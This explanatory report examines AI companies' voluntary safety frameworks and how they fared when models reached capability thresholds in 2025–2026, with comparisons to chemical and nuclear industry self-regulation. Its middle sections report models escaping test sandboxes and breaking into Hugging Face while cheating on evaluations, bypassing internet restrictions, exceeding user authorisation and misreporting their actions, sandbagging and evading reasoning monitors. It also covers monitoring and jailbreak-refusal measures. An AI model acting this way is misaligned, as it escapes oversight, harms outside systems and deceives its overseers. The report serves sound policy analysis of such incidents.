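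The replacement threshold is much higher. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress takes one, and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the change. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times more effective each year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

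Anthropic has redefined this threshold twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold isn't reached if AI does much of the research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress the same, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it reasons that a steady pace suggests this hasn't begun. That is defensible, but it means AI could take over much of the company's research without reaching the threshold.

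### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens up a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

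OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development", which is the closest the framework comes to a promise to pause. OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and meeting it, and it decides for itself whether the standard is good enough.

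The framework replaced an earlier one under which, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It also removed political persuasion from the list of dangers that could hold up a release. Under the new framework, if OpenAI could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it might lower its own requirements in that area. It would have to conclude that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

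These conditions are stricter than news reports suggested, but they still allow safeguards to weaken considerably. Suppose safeguards have a strength from 0 to 100, OpenAI's are at 80, and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 30. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. If every developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above the least careful one, and each might truthfully claim that its own change added little risk because the rival's model was already available. OpenAI's advisers also consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce an adjustment at that stage.

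In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still revising its rules for Critical models when it had one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity and announced that the framework would "evolve". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and linked to the 2025 framework. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the written safety arguments it now wanted before any major training run.

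Google DeepMind first published a framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Under the 2025 versions, when a model reaches a threshold, the company releases it only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the February version, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's rewrite a year later relied on much the same idea but attracted far more anger, presumably because Anthropic had originally promised more.

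### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At each company, the few people who decide whether a model may go ahead also have a large say in the rules. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | In-house experts, who draft a risk report | A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints |
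| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
| What the board can do | It must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing | It may reverse a decision |
| Who changes the rules | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after the advisory group's recommendation |
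| Notice of changes | Publication by the day the change takes effect | None stated |

OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and can decide without waiting for the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". Anthropic's rules are somewhat tighter. When its case relies heavily on rivals, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was created to keep the company to its public mission, must approve it. The board must also consult the trust before changing the policy. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. None of these arrangements gives anyone outside the company a veto.

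The lack of notice may matter more than who signs off on a change. If a company had to announce changes six months ahead, the existing rules would still govern any model it was about to finish. Anthropic can publish a new rule and release a model under it on the same day without breaking the law or its own policy. It keeps old versions and a log of changes online, so outsiders can reconstruct what it promised and when. That record helps people judge the company afterwards, but a rival deciding whether to pause needs to know what the rule will be months from now.

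### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main reason was competition. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

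The argument holds only if rivals would carry on regardless, Anthropic's continued presence at the front does more good than its additional models do harm, and a pause would not change anyone's mind. GovAI doubts the last condition. It thinks a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Nobody can check this, because no leading developer has stopped on those grounds for long enough.

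Any leading developer can make the same argument about the others. If all of them accept it, none pauses, and each can cite the others as its reason. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section. Anthropic is right that one company can't escape it by changing its own policy, but each company that acts on this argument also makes it a little stronger for its competitors.

The second reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The top step of RAND's five-step scale of security for model weights should stop the most capable state hackers, even when the theft is a top priority for them. Anthropic quoted RAND's view that this level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If the old policy had come to require it, Anthropic would have faced an indefinite pause. The company considered defining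 its upper safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

This is a better argument than the first for changing the rule, since a company will drop a promise it can't possibly keep, but it doesn't explain why the change went so far. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for safeguards that were expensive but feasible. Instead, it moved even RAND's fourth step, which aims to stop most theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already has against chemical and biological misuse, to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and to pursue a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

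### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. It covers three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. In the third, a single competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

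Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, those that reach the threshold for automated research. A model that could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon does not trigger either promise. Most discussion of if-then commitments started from that example, so this is a large change in what the company commits to do when a model reaches a threshold.

The first delay is also limited, because Anthropic will hold back only while it believes it has a significant lead, and every week of delay shortens that lead. If it is four months ahead, it can delay for at most about four months, even if the safeguards take longer.

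The second promise is harder to trigger than it looks, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. Suppose there are five, and Anthropic has a 90% chance of obtaining such evidence for each. If the chances are independent, it has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of obtaining it for all five. With a 70% chance for each, that falls to 17%. In the previous section's assurance game, a developer did better by pausing once it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to pause. A developer that waits for strong evidence about everyone will therefore sometimes proceed when pausing would have served it better. If every company adopted the same condition, each could wait for the others to go first.

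Anthropic has promised no delay in the case most people worry about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. This is because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead in such a race and could not show that everyone else was being careful.

In April 2026, after readers had asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4, the company said it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix does not cover. This may be sincere, and employees who want to argue for a pause can cite it. But every company is free to pause, and nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to consider it.

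### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on what the company does, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

Part of Karnofsky's defence is that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, though some outsiders believed it was. Karnofsky concedes that the move away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change in version 3.0. Defenders can also point out that the escape clause made the old promise conditional on what rivals did, and that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document.

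The escape clause is a weaker defence than it seems, because Anthropic did not invoke it but replaced the whole rule in advance. The clause would have applied only once a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would then have had to make its case to the government. The replacement also reversed the default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will often be the case, it can now continue where the old rule required it to wait.

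GovAI's assessment moved from rather negative to more positive. It thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead. The loss of the pause troubled GovAI less than it did others, partly because GovAI had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out.

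If well-informed observers already doubted Anthropic's promise, it deterred little, and the public lost less than the critics suppose when Anthropic dropped it. But GovAI notes that the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and didn't correct it. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of that impression has a fair complaint, even though the policy had always allowed for changes.

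GovAI also thought Anthropic could have offered more in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. GovAI argued that if the problem really was collective, the company ought to push harder for regulation. By November 2026, Anthropic was doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed a law with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

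### Did the policy tie Anthropic's hands?

A self-imposed rule binds a company only if keeping it costs less than either breaking it openly or revising it. Suppose a pause would cost $200 million, an open breach would cost $500 million in lost trust, and a well-explained revision would cost $50 million. Pausing is cheaper than an open breach, but revising the rule is cheaper still, so the rule binds the company only to pauses that cost less than $50 million.

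Anthropic's experience fits this fairly well. The policy led the company to act when doing so was manageable. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and later judged the burden on its operations reasonable. Its published goals seem to have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished nearly three months early, although Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met the goal. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before any model reached the higher safety levels, where compliance looked likely to become very burdensome.

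The revision reduced trust in Anthropic, at least among people who follow AI safety closely, but it did not keep investors away. Anthropic's shares began trading nine months later, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. The share price doesn't show what investors thought of the revision, and some may have welcomed it.

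Anthropic never had to choose whether to pause under the old rule, so it would be wrong to conclude that it would have refused. A rule that nobody can change is not obviously better, since the field has moved on from the chatbots the 2023 text was written for. A board should be able to amend a safety rule if it discovers the rule is doing harm. But the company that a pause would hurt also decides whether the rule still makes sense, and it can act on its decision the same day.

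Later in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from that month to January, which Amodei described as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. So a company can show restraint without a rule requiring it. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not have predicted this from Anthropic's policy in October, and they can't tell from it whether Anthropic would do the same again.

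## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerned a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon, and the first real test of such a commitment involved the same danger. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was too weak to give such help. Its policy called for the ASL-3 safeguards, which include better protection against theft of the weights and stronger defences against people seeking weapons advice. Anthropic put them in place and released the model.

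OpenAI reached a similar point a month later. It warned that future models might let amateurs reproduce biological agents that experts already knew how to make, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI, alarmă reală* (Mediafax). The company promised more tests and new precautions but didn't say when the first such model would arrive. It soon treated a new product as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

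Both companies added safeguards before release when they only suspected that their models had reached the thresholds. Neither announced a halt to training or gave up a product. The thresholds don't fully explain the safeguards, since an attack traced to a chatbot could ruin the company that made it, and both companies therefore had reason to block weapons advice anyway. Respecting these thresholds also lost them little business, because hardly any paying customer needs help growing a dangerous virus.

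### Claude Mythos

Cybersecurity is a harder test, because the skill that lets a model break into software is close to the skill that programmers pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of this "large increase in capabilities".

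Anthropic instead gave access to a limited set of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a card for a model it was not selling.

No threshold seems to have required this. Anthropic's promises to delay applied to models that could automate AI research, not to models that were good at hacking. The decision only kept a finished model off general sale and did not stop any training.

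Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic's stated goal of eventually letting its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to its existing partners and a small group of other defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

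The delay presumably cost Anthropic some sales, though the publicity and the early access for large customers may have made up for part of the loss. The delay also gave defenders a head start of several weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's hardest test began in July 2026, when several models whose hacking ability it was measuring escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this mainly to agents that were trying to cheat by looking for answers online. Nearly all the problems the agents discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had solved. The model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for research.

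Warnings began in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company later concluded that the system's current version would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in.

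A threshold that governs release could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. OpenAI runs such tests partly to learn which safeguards a model will need, so it had left out many of the protections included in customers' versions. Its framework required adequate safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, was rated High.

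### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, less than three weeks after discovering the break-in, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the break-in. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, because Astra had done so well in recent tests.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the critical level. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

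Over the next few weeks OpenAI gathered stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

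These results are easier to interpret than the biology results of 2025. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on their own computer and see whether the attack works, but they can't let an amateur build a real biological weapon.

### What stopped in August

OpenAI's framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

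| What stopped | What prompted it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Running models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared jobs one by one |
| Some reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Mainly the incident | Two weeks |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | The possible Critical rating | From 7 August until each job met the rules |
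| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, apparently for a future version of Astra | Both | Until 28 August |

OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt on 18 August. TechSpot, a technology news site, objected that the company never said when its slowdown had started or when it would end. But the announcement described the two weeks as already over, so they must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of the 6th. An OpenAI engineer had also told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

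The best-known pause of the summer therefore seems to have been a response to the incident, not to the threshold. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the incident led to the pause in training, while the evidence about Astra led to further security restrictions. OpenAI made this less clear in August when it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, it was speaking of the safeguards as a whole, and added that the incident had made them more urgent.

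The threshold's effects were narrower but are easier to trace. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, such as a web browser, during training or evaluation. After the 7 August finding, it extended this requirement to every internal use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and stopped the jobs that didn't meet them. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August.

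It is harder to tell why OpenAI held back the largest run, because both the incident and Astra's abilities gave it reason to. OpenAI delayed the run while it ran smaller experiments and looked for better evidence that its models would behave as intended. When it restarted the run on 28 August, it kept some smaller experiments on hold.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Experts estimated that the computing for its investigation of the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The delay was probably the largest cost, but outsiders can't put a figure on it.

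### Pressure from Washington and from staff

OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful. The Trump administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on it the week of the Astra announcement. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

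TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown, and reproduced a post of his dated 10 August. If that post was the threat, it came too late to have prompted the two-week halt or the restrictions on Astra, though it could have made OpenAI keener to publicise them.

Employees may have had more influence. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. This is one observer's opinion, but it fits the earlier point that staff are more likely than customers to hold a company to its promises.

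General political pressure can't explain why OpenAI stopped some training and Anthropic didn't, because both companies faced the same Congress and administration. Both also had models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet a few days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI differed in having a more serious incident and a rule about Critical models. Because the incident and the rule came within three weeks of each other, we can't tell how much each contributed to the hold on the largest run.

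### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and suggested people might come to see it as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had a great deal to gain from selling it.

OpenAI withheld the model's full hacking ability from ordinary customers. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to add defenders through a restricted-access programme. It trained the public version to refuse harmful requests more reliably and set a stricter limit for accounts that looked risky. It also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

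In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not be enough against a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and can act against suspicious accounts.

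OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules on its own initiative. The company designed a test around the July incident, giving models very hard hacking problems and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs depend on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were different, so both findings can be correct, but the second makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model.

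OpenAI said the main remaining risk was that Astra had become harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and said it had seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

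This is a problem for thresholds as well as safeguards. OpenAI relied on monitoring in both training and release, and a model that can underperform unnoticed may seem to be below a threshold it has reached. The framework set no threshold for how hard a model could be to monitor. OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day of the release and promised to keep investigating.

OpenAI warned that the restrictions might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including some that had nothing to do with security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI admitted the restrictions would keep some businesses and agencies from using the model to fix their own systems.

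### Was the release ever in doubt?

There is a good case that the threshold worked. OpenAI had written down in advance what would count as dangerous, and it restricted Astra within a day of deciding that the model might qualify. It also strengthened the safeguards before it sold the model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's August slowdown a positive sign. She sees pacing AI development as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting a fixed period.

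The dates are also consistent with a less flattering account, in which OpenAI was always going to release Astra and the threshold only set the terms of the release. The 7 August announcement already referred to making the safeguards "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. It had restarted its largest run four days before that post, and it judged its own safeguards throughout.

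The second account fits the evidence better, but it is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI's framework is meant to set conditions for releasing a dangerous model, and a company that meets them has done what it promised. To know whether the threshold could have stopped the release, we would need a case where the safeguards fell short and OpenAI admitted it.

OpenAI might have restricted Astra's hacking ability even without a threshold. Anthropic apparently had no rule requiring a limited release of Claude Mythos, yet it kept its strongest hacking tools for selected partners and sold everyone else a version with safeguards. The Critical threshold probably made more difference inside OpenAI, where it led to stricter monitoring and security before the model went on sale. It also gave the company a reason to warn the public and the government four weeks before the release.

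Some critics thought the slowdown was partial. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping". OpenAI did continue the Astra work that met its new rules, along with other research and product work. Axios also saw no guarantee that either company would take enough time. Freedman said that how long and how strong their efforts would be depended on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment internally.

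Others thought OpenAI had acted too late. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, called some of OpenAI's conduct before the July incident highly negligent. He thought the company had behaved much better since, but was still slow to disclose other incidents. In early September, for example, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

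The criticism that OpenAI acted too late is convincing for its monitoring of internal tests, which it tightened only after missing two months of warnings. The criticism is weaker for Astra, because OpenAI restricted the model before releasing it and before it had caused any known harm.

### The September decisions

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of its behaviour in tests, not because of a capability threshold. The model had gone beyond what users had authorised and had sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

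This is better evidence of restraint than the Astra release, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But it lost less than it might have, because it had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a spokesperson saying that more would follow soon.

OpenAI's broadest pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and used it to reach a public chatbot. It had been searching for information about a person, but the search tool OpenAI had provided kept returning irrelevant results. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet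 restrictions* quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

The incident showed the limits of the safeguards from August. Monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert unless they could show the alert was false. Either OpenAI did not class this alert as one of the most serious, or its staff missed the deadline. The company later built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

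OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and has since kept its most advanced models off the live internet during training. After the July break-in, the company had left a few connections open for tasks such as logging. OpenAI had its own agents attack those connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

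In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The reviews cover the model's behaviour and the strength of its containment as well as its abilities, so they address the problems that led to both September decisions.

OpenAI later said that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company cited the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

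## Do companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

The oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023, so there is no long record of how well such promises last. Chemical and nuclear power companies have made voluntary safety promises for decades, and researchers have studied what the companies did afterwards.

### The chemical industry grades itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

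*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes containing more than 100 practices in areas such as waste, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required each company to have a programme for reducing pollution but let it decide how much to reduce, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

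The programme's effect is easier to check than that of most voluntary promises, because American plants, members or not, have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with what they estimated a plant of its size and type would normally emit, so that a plant didn't look bad just because it was large.

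The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, they cleaned up no faster than the companies that stayed out, and in some statistical models they were slower. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only the non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside critics' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, joining gave members some protection from scrutiny.

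The evidence that members improved more slowly is not conclusive. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier.

Companies that chose to join may also have differed from the rest in ways nobody measured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) address this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using a method they explain in an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. A company usually joins with all its plants at once. If officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up a plant there, the company has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, though nobody has put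 pressure on that plant. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme comes closer to an experiment, provided that cleaner methods don't spread between a company's plants.

Their study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The figure depends on the method, but neither pair of researchers found that the promise made members cleaner.

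The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran that found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and no longer found this advantage. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to prevent a disaster that people could trace to its model, but less reason to worry about harm that it shares with the whole world.

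### Did outside inspectors help?

In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question, so about one in ten of the plants called gave full answers. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

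From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent inspector and renew it every three years. Critics had wanted this kind of check, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

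These results don't prove that certification had no effect. Government regulation had largely caught up with the programme's requirements by then, which may have left certification little to add. But the inspectors certified how companies managed safety and pollution, and a company can have excellent procedures for deciding how much to pollute and still pollute a lot. Anthropic's yearly outside check has a similar gap because it also covers only procedures.

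### Nuclear power companies grade one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Rees describes its surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*. As the title suggests, each company's future depended on the others, because another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them.

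The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two on the report.

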